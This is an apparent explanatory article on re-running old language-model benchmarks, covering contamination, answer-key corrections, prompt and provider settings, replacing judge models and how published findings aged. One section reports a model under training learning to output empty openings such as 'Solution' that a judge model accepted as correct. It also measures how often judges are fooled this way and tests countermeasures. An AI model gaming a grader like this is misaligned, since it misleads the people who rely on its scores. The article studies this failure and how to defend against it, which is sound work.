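A lower score on the fresh questions may simply mean that they are harder. A model trained before the original benchmark came out can help to measure this, because it can't have seen either set. Suppose these are the scores on 817 old questions and 200 fresh ones:

| Model | Old questions | Fresh questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
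| Trained before publication | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| Trained after publication | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

The older model's result suggests that the fresh questions are three points harder. The other seven points of the newer model's drop may come from contamination. But if we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error of these seven points is 4.9, so the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +17, and 200 fresh questions are too few to show a leak here. The calculation also assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points.

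A benchmark's owner can get a similar comparison by keeping some of the questions or solutions secret from the start. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4 it has 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on the shared and withheld parts. In Tiers 1–3 the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4 it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

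Neither difference was statistically significant. The 10-point difference in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with no advantage or with one of more than 20 points. The comparison also used the uncorrected problems, and the errors may not have been evenly split between the two parts. The results therefore provide no good evidence that OpenAI's access helped the model, but they don't rule out a moderate effect.

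Bang and colleagues' benchmark combines existing tasks with new ones that generate fresh questions for each evaluation, some of them from Wikipedia, so a model can't have memorised them. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that results are harder to reproduce when two teams give their models different questions, so they require that scores vary little from one version of the test to the next. Another drawback when checking an old claim is that the models in the original study never answered the new questions.

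Even when a model does equally well on old and fresh questions, contamination remains possible. The model may have seen the old questions but been strong enough to answer them without that help. A few leaked questions may raise the average too little to notice. The developer may also have trained the model on many similar problems, which would raise both scores. Once researchers have sent fresh questions to a company's model, the company has a copy, so those questions may no longer be a fair test of later versions.

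### Scoring with both keys

A corrected key makes new scores more accurate but breaks the link to the published ones. Researchers can keep the link by scoring every model both ways:

1. Score all the models with the original key and keep their answers.
2. Check the questions that strong models fail, those with unusual response patterns, and a random sample of the rest. The reviewers should see the question and the sources, but not which model gave which answer.
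3. Correct the key or remove the question, and record the reason. Then score the stored answers again, and re-run any question whose wording has changed.
4. Publish both scores for every model, along with the list of changes.

Model A scored 62% and Model B 88% on the 200 first-aid questions. Suppose the reviewers correct the answers to six questions and remove four ambiguous ones. On the six corrected questions, Model A matched two of the old answers and matches one of the new ones, while Model B matched none of the old answers and matches all six new ones. Each model also loses a point it had gained on one of the removed questions.

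| | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 124 of 200 (62.0%) | 122 of 196 (62.2%) |
| Model B | 176 of 200 (88.0%) | 181 of 196 (92.3%) |
| Gap | 26.0 points | 30.1 points |

Model B's score on the original key shows whether it beats the published 62%, and the corrected key gives a better estimate of each model's knowledge. If a paper reported only Model B's 92.3% on the corrected key next to Model A's old 62%, a few points of the difference would be due to the reviewers' corrections.

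Epoch AI follows part of this procedure. It publishes the number of problems it corrected and removed in each part of FrontierMath, and it keeps a separate page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, for the earlier version. It can't publish a full list of changes without revealing problems that it keeps private to prevent leaks. The TruthfulQA questions have been public since 2021, so anyone who corrects the answer key can list every change.

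## Reproducing the prompts and the scoring

Two teams can run the same questions on the same model with the same answer key and still report different scores, because one may word the prompt differently, cut replies off sooner or use a stricter rule for reading them. Researchers who re-run an old benchmark should copy the original conditions where possible and record any differences.

### What to keep the same

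A run has more settings than most papers report. Researchers should record at least:

- the full prompt, including any examples and any system message (standing instructions that the model receives before the question)
- the temperature and other sampling settings
- the reasoning effort, a setting on many current models that controls how long they reason before answering
- the limit on output tokens
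- the tools available to the model and the scaffold that runs them
- the model snapshot or, for an open-weight model, the exact file
- the provider, the type of connection and the date

Reproducing TruthfulQA's main task means putting the same six trivia questions before each item and setting the temperature to zero. But a current model may not accept an old setting, or the setting may affect it differently. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) repeated three benchmarks of how well language models respond to people who describe mental-health problems. For one of them, it ran the judge models at temperature 0, except for GPT-5, which required temperature 1.

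The token limit caused more trouble, because many newer models reason before they answer and the reasoning counts towards the limit. Some of the replacement models used most of their tokens on reasoning and returned incomplete or empty replies. Sprigler and colleagues raised the limit for these models from as little as 512 tokens to 4,096. The higher limit probably reproduces the original conditions better, because it leaves the newer models room to finish their answers.

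Even the name of a downloadable model can be too vague to identify the version used. On MentalBench, one of the three benchmarks, the original judge model gave the same models almost the same scores as in the original study. But the scores for three open-weight models, Qwen-3 and two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, changed substantially, in some cases by more than a point on a five-point scale. Sprigler and colleagues suspect that their versions of these models behave differently from the original ones. They asked the original authors where they had obtained the models but received no reply.

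The token limit may also have affected the scores, because these models can reason before answering and the team raised MentalBench's 512-token limit only for Gemini models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Qwen-3 scored 4.85 for empathy but only 2.60 for guidance, which would make sense if the limit cut off its replies before the advice.

### Prompts and scaffolds

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared how four public programs run GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions with four options each:

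| Program | Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | yes | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | yes | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | no | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | no | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then ran one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, with different prompts and temperatures. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single configuration varied by about as much. The six-point range is therefore no evidence that the prompt or temperature mattered, though a real effect of a few points would be hard to detect with only 198 questions.

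According to Epoch AI, the prompt usually makes little difference to modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks, but it mattered more for earlier models. GPT-3, for example, gained 38 points on TruthfulQA from a better prompt. A new prompt may therefore change an old model's score much more than a new model's, which is another reason to run the bridge model with both prompts.

The scaffold matters more for agents, because it determines their tools as well as the wording of the prompt. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. By comparison, the best published score there rose by six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit. Someone who compares an old score from one scaffold with a new score from another could easily credit the model with a gain that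 came from the scaffold.

The right scaffold depends on what researchers want to show. To compare two models, they can run both in the same simple scaffold. To find the limit of what current AI can do, they need leading products such as Claude Code, even though these are harder to reproduce. If they tune the scaffold separately for each model, they may overfit it to the benchmark.

Web search is a particular problem for old benchmarks because an agent with internet access may find the original dataset or a site that has copied parts of it. This could happen with TruthfulQA, whose questions and reference answers are public. Evaluators therefore have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

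### Connections and providers

The software connection to a model can also affect its score. OpenAI reports that its newer connection, the Responses API, raises SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 3% compared with the older Chat Completions format, which most providers imitate. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own connection and the standard one on tau-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated user.

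Several companies may host the same open-weight model. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else constant and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts. It found several causes:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once.
- Some returned empty or broken-off replies before the model had reached the token limit.
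- Some applied a lower token limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, which several providers didn't allow.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels of effort.

Epoch AI considers the provider the largest source of variation in access to a model. However, its test counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. For its own leaderboard, Epoch AI normally makes sure no errors remain before reporting a score. The differences in the test therefore partly reflect how reliable the providers were, and a careful evaluator could avoid some of those differences.

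Providers had more trouble with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the established Qwen3. Such bugs are common after a release, and providers fix them over time. They affect leaderboards that publish scores on the first day more than re-runs of old benchmarks, which can usually wait a few weeks. Before the main run, researchers can also check that the chosen provider reproduces a known score for the model, ideally one from the developer's own service.

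### Developers' scores and independent runs

With so many settings to choose from, a developer could pick the ones that make its model look best. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI checked the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models against its own runs:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
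| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so its row uses a third party's result that the company endorsed. None of the differences is statistically significant. The seven scores that developers published are on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

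This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the test would have missed a score inflated by less than about four to six points. It also covers only one model per company and one benchmark with a simple format. A developer's GPQA score can therefore refute a claim that differs from it by 20 points, but it can't settle a difference of two points. On benchmarks for agents, where the scaffold can change a score by 15%, developers' figures need more caution.

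### When the provider hides token probabilities

Researchers can't compute TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice scores, MC1 and MC2, for today's closed models, because the providers don't reveal the probability of each reference answer. Probabilities for the tokens the model generates don't help, because the model seldom writes a reference answer word for word.

In principle, researchers could ask the question many times and count how often the exact reference answer appears. But if an answer has ten tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 0.3, the probability of the whole answer is 0.3¹⁰, so the model would write it about once in 170,000 replies. Each question also has several reference answers.

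Many researchers therefore show the model the options and ask for a letter. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, used this format for the first 60 TruthfulQA questions. One prompt contains a question about what CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, did in 2012. Four options follow, with an instruction to reply with one letter and nothing else. The correct answer is A, the discovery of the Higgs boson.

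This test differs from MC1. The prompt lists all the options together, so the model can rule some out, whereas MC1 evaluates each answer separately. An answer's length no longer lowers its probability. The order of the options now matters, because a model that always replied "A" would score 100% if the harness always put the correct answer first. Researchers should therefore shuffle the options and record the order.

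The wrong options also affect the difficulty. In the CERN example, they are the launch of the first satellite, the invention of the World Wide Web and the achievement of nuclear fusion. None of these is a popular myth about 2012, so a model can reject them with general knowledge, even if it tends to repeat myths in its own answers.

Researchers can measure the effect of the format by running an open-weight model both ways, with token probabilities and with letters. The effect may differ for a closed model, especially one that reasons before choosing a letter, so it is best to compare a new model's letter score with older models' letter scores rather than with the MC1 figures from 2021.

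### Finding the answer in a reply

Once a model has replied, the harness has to find its answer. For multiple-choice questions it usually searches for a fixed pattern, such as the word "Answer", a colon and a letter from A to D. These invented replies all choose C:

| Reply | What the harness finds |
|---|---|
| "Answer: C" | C |
| "The answer is C" | nothing |
| "Answer: C", with formatting marks between the colon and the letter | nothing |
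| "Answer: A looks tempting, but C is correct" | A |
| Reasoning that leads to C but stops at the token limit | nothing |

If the harness marks a reply as wrong whenever it can't extract an answer, a model can lose points for its style. Suppose the harness finds 140 correct answers, 46 wrong ones and 12 replies with no readable answer among the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The reported score is 70.7%. If a person reads the 12 replies and finds the correct answer in ten of them, the score rises to 75.8%. Harnesses should therefore count such replies separately, and researchers should read them before attributing the lost points to the model's ability.

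A looser pattern finds more answers but can also pick up the wrong letter, as in the fourth reply. Researchers who change the pattern should apply the new one to every model's stored replies. Otherwise, the correction would benefit only the new model's score.

Fixed rules are even less reliable for answers that can take many forms, such as formulas or short phrases. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared methods of checking a response against a reference answer on VerifyBench, a set of human-graded responses. The rule-based program math-verify was right about 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o and 96% for OpenAI's o1. On a harder set, the figures were 76%, 84% and 89%. However, VerifyBench also contains multiple-choice and text answers, which a mathematics checker is probably poorly suited to judge.

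### The end of GPT-judge

GPT-judge, the original judge model for TruthfulQA's written answers, was a fine-tuned version of Curie, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. OpenAI later announced that users with fine-tuned models of this generation would have to build replacements on a newer base model to continue after 4 January 2024. An OpenAI email to users, reproduced in the forum post *PSA*, lists Curie among the models that would shut down that day.

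OpenAI offered babbage-002 and davinci-002 as successor base models, but it has since scheduled these for shutdown too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the dates as 28 September 2026 for the two models and 23 October 2026 for their fine-tuned versions. Since May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on OpenAI's platform have been unable to start. A newcomer who wants to rebuild GPT-judge therefore has to use another company's model.

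The research institute Ai2 has trained two open replacement judges on Meta's open-weight LLaMA 2 model, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness. On the page for the first, *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B*, Ai2 lists Curie as unavailable "as of" 8 February 2024, which is the date of the note rather than of the shutdown. Anyone can download the new judges, so no company can withdraw them in the same way.

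Ai2's truthfulness judge receives only the question and the answer, followed by the word "True:", and replies yes or no. In one example, it rejects the statement that Denver Airport lies under the city of Denver. Because the judge doesn't receive the reference answers, it relies on what it learned in training. Researchers who corrected the answer key would therefore have to retrain the judge to change its verdicts. Ai2 intends the judge for new models' answers to the original TruthfulQA questions and warns that it may fail on other questions.

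*TruthFlow* instead gave GPT-4 the correct and incorrect reference answers and asked for a verdict on each response. Such a judge can use a corrected answer key immediately. But OpenAI has scheduled its remaining GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo snapshots for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so researchers will soon have to replace this judge too. A newer judge, *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multi truth judge*, has open weights. According to a hosting company's description, it also receives a reference answer, and it covers English, Spanish, Basque, Catalan and Galician.

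Any of these judges may give different verdicts from GPT-judge, which made mistakes of its own. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-judge on the human participant's answers, which were unlike anything in its training data, and report that it agreed with the human raters on 89.5% of them. About 94% of these answers were true, so a judge that labeled every answer true would have agreed with the raters more often.

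If GPT-judge was wrong on 10.5% of answers and 94% were true, its estimate of the participant's score could have been anywhere from 83.5% to 95.5%. The estimate would be lowest if every error was a true answer marked false, and highest if GPT-judge marked every false answer true and the remaining errors were true answers marked false. This uncertainty matters more as models improve, because most of their answers will also be true.

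### How much a new judge changes the scores

Sprigler and colleagues also had to replace the judge models for one of their three benchmarks, MentalChat16K, which originally used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro to rate replies from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. Neither was still available, so the team used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both gave lower scores than their predecessors on nearly every quality. The drop was largest for active listening, empathy and consideration of the whole situation, and smaller for safety and open-mindedness.

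The team says the rated replies are identical to the original ones. But it also reports that six of 2,000 replies could not be produced properly because the questions were too long for the models, which suggests that the team regenerated the replies. Some of the drop may therefore come from the replies rather than the judges.

Their results for another benchmark, CounselBench, allow a clearer comparison, because several current judges rated the same set of systems under the same conditions. The table shows five of the eight judges and their average ratings for overall quality, from 1 to 5. The last column is for replies written by people:

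| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.84 | 4.01 | 3.98 | 3.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.76 | 4.23 | 4.01 | 3.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.00 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.57 |

All the judges score the human replies below the models' replies, but the size of the gap depends on the judge. GPT-4.1 leads the human replies by 0.83 points when GPT-5 is the judge and by only 0.43 when Llama 3.1 is. Llama 3.1 also gives all three models the maximum score, so the benchmark looks saturated with this judge but not with GPT-5.

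Replacing the judge and the questions at the same time makes the change even harder to interpret. Scale AI's MultiChallenge benchmark tests whether models remember instructions and stay consistent in long conversations. A judge model answers a yes-or-no question about each final reply. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that they switched the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro and revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous. Agreement between the judge and human raters rose by more than five points.

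This probably made the benchmark more accurate, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge and how much from the clearer tasks. Gupta and Siegel say that the revisions didn't alter the basic difficulty, but they give no scores that would test this. They could have separated the two effects by scoring stored answers to the unchanged tasks with both judges. They re-ran the latest leading models under the new conditions, so those scores are comparable with each other. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 65.7%, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 63.4%. The judge belongs to the same model family as Gemini 3 Pro, so it would be worth checking this narrow lead with a judge from another company.

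### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge model can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still accept an answer with no content. Zhao and colleagues noticed this when they used a judge model to reward another model during training. The model being trained learned to write little more than openings such as "Solution", and the judge kept marking them as correct.

They then tested judges on questions from five datasets, mostly about mathematics and general reasoning. Each judge received the question, the correct reference answer and one of ten worthless responses, such as a blank space, a colon or "Thought process:". The table shows how often some of them accepted these responses. The last column gives their agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

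| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |

Claude 4 Sonnet, acting as a judge, most often accepted a worthless response when it was a blank space in reply to a question from the MATH benchmark. Qwen2.5 72B accepted worthless responses about five times as often as the 7B version, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Asking the judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help, and it made the smaller Qwen model much worse.

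Two other measures worked better. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, so that Qwen2.5 72B only compared the response with the reference answer, its acceptance rate on MATH fell from 78.7% to 2.8%. But on a dataset of general reasoning questions, where judges often need the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. They also trained their own judges on 20,000 additional examples of empty openings. The smaller judge accepted only 0.1% of the worthless responses on average and still agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did.

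These failures matter for re-runs because providers sometimes return blank or broken-off replies. If the judge accepts a blank, a failed connection counts as a correct answer. TruthfulQA has a similar problem even with a perfect judge, because an answer that asserts nothing false counts as truthful. The simplest protection is for the harness to set aside empty replies before judging. Newer judges may do better than those in the table, and researchers can check this by sending them a few blank answers and openings.

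### Replacing a judge

Researchers who need a new judge should first use it to rescore stored answers from the old study. Because the answers are the same, any change in the scores comes from the judge. If the old judge marked 60% of a model's answers as true and the new one marks 66%, a new model's score from the new judge is not directly comparable with the published 60%.

This comparison doesn't show which judge is right. For that, people have to label a random sample of the answers as true or false without seeing the judges' verdicts or the names of the models. The labels can then be used to calculate each judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of false answers it rejects.

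If p is the real share of true answers, the judge accepts p × sensitivity correctly and (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. The observed rate is the sum of the two. Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 marks 85% of a new model's answers as true. The corrected rate is (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.75 / 0.85, or about 88%. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, about 721 answers are then true. The judge marks about 685 of those as true, plus about 10 of the 96 false ones, for a total of 695, or 85%.

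The correction can also lower a score. If the same judge marks 58% of an old model's answers as true, the corrected rate is 56.5%. The gap between the two models then grows from 27 points to about 32. As long as a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models, its errors make the difference between them look smaller than it is.

But a judge may not make the same mistakes with both models, so researchers have to measure its error rates on the new model's answers too. Current models may write more of the long or carefully qualified answers that GPT-judge had trouble with. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper on making models more truthful, provides some evidence that style matters. It compares GPT-judge's ratings with the authors' own blind ratings of answers from one model with and without the method. GPT-judge slightly overestimated truthfulness. It didn't favour either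 version, which the paper attributes to how little the method changed the style of the answers.

With the same observed rate of 85%, different error rates lead to quite different results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 88.2% |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 96.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 84.6% |

If the judge's sensitivity was 0.95 on GPT-3's short answers but is 0.88 on the new model's longer ones, using the old sensitivity would underestimate the new model by eight points. If the new model's false statements are harder to spot, the judge's specificity falls, and using the old specificity would overestimate the model.

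Estimating the error rates from human labels adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 of the new model's answers and find about 176 true and 24 false. The corrected rate of 88% then has a margin of error of almost five points, including the sampling error from the 817 questions. If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be about three points. The estimate of specificity is especially rough because it is based on only 24 false answers.

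Researchers who only want to estimate the new model's score can use the human labels more directly. They have people label one sample of the answers the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. If 98.6% of the accepted answers and 29.4% of the rejected ones are true, the estimated share of true answers is 0.85 × 0.986 + 0.15 × 0.294, which is again about 88%. Sampling the two groups separately lets researchers check more of the rejected answers, which are rare when a model does well but may contain many of the judge's mistakes.

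## How claims about capabilities and failures held up

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, re-tested 50 widely cited findings about language models. They repeated each paper's setup on 20 large and small models, both open and closed, that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, 22 of the findings had largely disappeared and another 17 had weakened.

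### Measuring what remains of a finding

One finding may be about how often models invent something and another about the gap between two scores. To compare them, Queen and Zou calculate a relative effect size for each finding:

e = effect in a newer model / effect in the original paper

If a newer model shows the full original effect, e is 1, and if it shows no effect at all, e is 0. A trend line fitted to the results of the 20 models, ordered by release date, gives the value of e on 30 September 2026. If a fifth or less of the original effect remains on that date, the verdict is "expired". The other verdicts are "weakened", "persists" and "strengthened".

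Suppose a paper reported that accuracy in arithmetic fell by 40 points when the problems used an unusual number base. These are invented results for five later models:

| Release date | Fall in accuracy | e |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months after the paper | 28 points | 0.7 |
| 18 months | 24 points | 0.6 |
| 24 months | 12 points | 0.3 |
| 30 months | 16 points | 0.4 |
| 36 months | 0 points | 0.0 |

The straight line that fits these values best, with t as the number of months since the paper, is:

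e = 0.4 − 0.0267 × (t − 24)

The line fell below the threshold of 0.2 after 31.5 months and stands at 0.08 at 36 months, so the finding has expired. But the model released at 30 months still loses 16 points, twice as much as the threshold allows. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a claim can expire while the effect stays strong in some models. For anyone using a particular model, that model's own result is therefore a better guide than the verdict.

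The trend over time can also reflect differences in model size. If most of the older models in a panel are small and most of the newer ones are large, an effect that only small models show will seem to fade with time. Comparing models of similar size, or successive versions of one product, would separate the effect of age from that of size.

Using a ratio to decide whether a claim has expired gives odd results for both large and small effects. If the original rate of invented citations was 55%, a rate of 11% in new models is low enough for the claim to count as expired, although a user would still notice it. The threshold for an original difference of five points is only one point.

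### Which findings lasted

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other bases, missing facts in the middle of a long text |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | the reversal curse, questions that need two linked facts, invented names of software packages, jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | mostly preferences and judgment |
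| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | judge models favouring their own answers, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

The reversal curse is the failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules.

Most of the findings that no longer hold described failures at tasks with a right answer. Developers can measure such errors and train against them, which probably explains why they faded sooner. A model's preference for its own writing can't be checked against a right answer, and users may even reward a model for praising what they like. This explanation doesn't cover every case, since newer models are worse at picking numbers evenly at random, which is a clearly defined task.

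The subject areas differ less than the examples suggest. Five of the nine findings about reasoning expired, as did six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception. Of the ten about models as judges, reviewers and raters, three persisted or strengthened. In the first two areas combined, 11 of 20 findings expired (55%), compared with 11 of the other 30 (37%). With so few findings, the 18-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

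"Expired" can also cover different outcomes. One of the 22 findings was that models prefer abstracts written by AI. In the fitted trend this preference has reversed, so the old claim no longer holds, but newer models may be biased towards human abstracts. Another finding was that models more often left questions unanswered in Arabic than in English. That gap would close if models answered more questions in Arabic or declined more in English, and the separate rate for each language is needed to tell which happened.

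The prime-number test in Zou's 2023 study of ChatGPT had a similar problem. GPT-3.5's accuracy on primes alone rose 79 points, from 7.4% to 86.8% (Fortune, 2023), but it rose only 27 points when the test included composite numbers. Re-running a test with exactly the original setup would preserve this kind of flaw.

### Fifteen months or sixteen

Queen and Zou write that most of the claims they tested no longer held or had become much weaker within 15 months of publication. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, gives an average of about 16 months for the traits that disappeared. The 15-month figure covers all 50 findings and counts weakening as well as expiry, while the 16-month figure is an average over the expired findings.

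Neither figure is the typical lifetime of a finding, because leaving out findings that still hold makes lifetimes look shorter than they are. Suppose three findings expire after 6, 12 and 30 months, and two others still hold after 36. The three expired findings lasted 16 months on average, but the median lifetime of all five is 30 months. In the Stanford study, 28 of the 50 findings had not expired.

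The publication dates add to this problem. According to UA.News, the papers appeared between late 2022 and late 2025. A finding from late 2025 had been public for less than a year by September 2026, so it could count as expired only if it had expired within that time. Findings from the earliest papers may have expired before the first model in the panel was released. For example, a finding from December 2022 that lasted 16 months would have expired in April 2024. The panel can show that the effect was gone by July 2024, but an earlier date has to come from extending the trend line backwards.

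The cases vary so much that the average predicts any one of them poorly. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematical problems about a month and a half after a paper described this behavior. The tendency to disproportionately describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

Fewer than half of the findings in the study stopped holding, and the ones that did had held for more than a year on average. Turner (2026) overstates this result in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post named after the study, by saying that most of these claims are no longer true after a few months.

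### How far the Stanford study can be trusted

Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings. This suits their purpose, because an outdated claim does more harm when it is widely cited, but it makes the 44% hard to apply to other papers. Even if the 50 were a random sample of findings about language models, the 95% interval would be about 30% to 58%. The sample is not random, and dramatic failures probably attract more citations than modest ones. Some dramatic results are partly luck, and these tend to shrink when repeated on any model.

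The panel contains none of the models from the earliest papers, such as GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. The relative effect size (e) therefore compares a new measurement with a published number, and a difference in prompts or scoring can look like progress. Queen and Zou include reproduction checks for this reason. The most useful check is a bridge model, which has a published result and is run again under the new setup. If the bridge model showed only half the published effect, a newer model with a quarter of the published effect would have an e of 0.5 relative to the bridge model, instead of 0.25, and the verdict might change.

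Smaller original effects require more items to re-test. Suppose a finding is a difference in accuracy between two prompts, with scores near 50%. If the original difference was 50 points, the threshold for expiry is 10 points, and 200 answers per prompt give a standard error of five points. If it was five points, the threshold is one point, and a standard error of half a point requires 20,000 answers per prompt. A trend over 20 models needs fewer answers from each model, but a verdict on a small effect is still much less certain than one on a large effect.

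The study repeats the experiment behind each claim to measure one effect, rather than re-running whole benchmarks. This is enough to test whether a main finding still holds, but it doesn't update all the scores in the original paper or show whether a failure that disappeared on average persists in one category of questions.

The study had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared. Turner says that Queen and Zou put it online themselves, as an interactive web page, and argues that the findings would probably have become outdated during months of review. That is a good reason to publish early, but the study covers 1,000 combinations of 50 findings and 20 models, and a mistake in one of the 50 setups would be easy to miss. Readers therefore have reason to check the setup behind a single verdict before relying on it.

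### The same 719 hypotheses a year later

Other researchers have repeated a complete set of questions instead of a single effect. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a test by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT whether the research had supported each one. They asked every question ten times, first in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini:

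| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Consistency between repeated answers | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Unsupported hypotheses correctly identified | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The gain of 3.5 points is statistically significant, but the last row shows that both models said "yes" to most hypotheses, whether or not the research had supported them. The researchers adjusted the scores for guessing on the assumption that a guess is right half the time. That is too low a baseline for this set. Let q be the share of hypotheses that the research supported. Even if GPT-5 mini was right about every one of those, its total score could only reach 80% if:

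q + 0.164 × (1 − q) ≥ 0.80

A program that always answered "yes" would have scored at least 76%. GPT-5 mini beat that score by at most four points, and GPT-3.5 by less than half a point.

The claim that ChatGPT is poor at spotting unsupported hypotheses held up in this re-run. However, the re-run covered only two inexpensive models, and a stronger one might do better. The task also involves some guessing, because the model sees only the hypothesis, and a sensible hypothesis can fail for reasons that nobody could work out from its wording. The low score is therefore better evidence of a tendency to agree than of a general inability to reason.

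### Planning

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench in 2022, and it became a standard source for the claim that language models can't plan. Its best-known part is Blocksworld. The model reads how some blocks are stacked and what the final arrangement should be, then writes a list of moves. Each move takes one block, which must have nothing on top of it. A program carries out the plan and checks whether it reaches the goal, so any plan that works counts as correct and the benchmark doesn't need a judge model.

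A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the logic but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, but a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do worse on the second.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran both versions, with 600 problems in each, on the models of the time:

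| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 35% | under 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, failed 2.2% of Blocksworld problems, compared with about 65% for GPT-4. Applied to these failure rates, the Stanford measure gives an e of 0.03, which would count as expired. On the other version, Mystery Blocksworld, the failure rate fell from more than 95% to 47.2%, an e of about 0.5.

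The team also tested o1-preview on harder problems. It had solved 97.8% of the original Blocksworld problems, but it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger ones that needed at least 20 moves. When the goal was impossible to reach, it recognised this in 27% of cases and wrote a complete but invalid plan in 54%.

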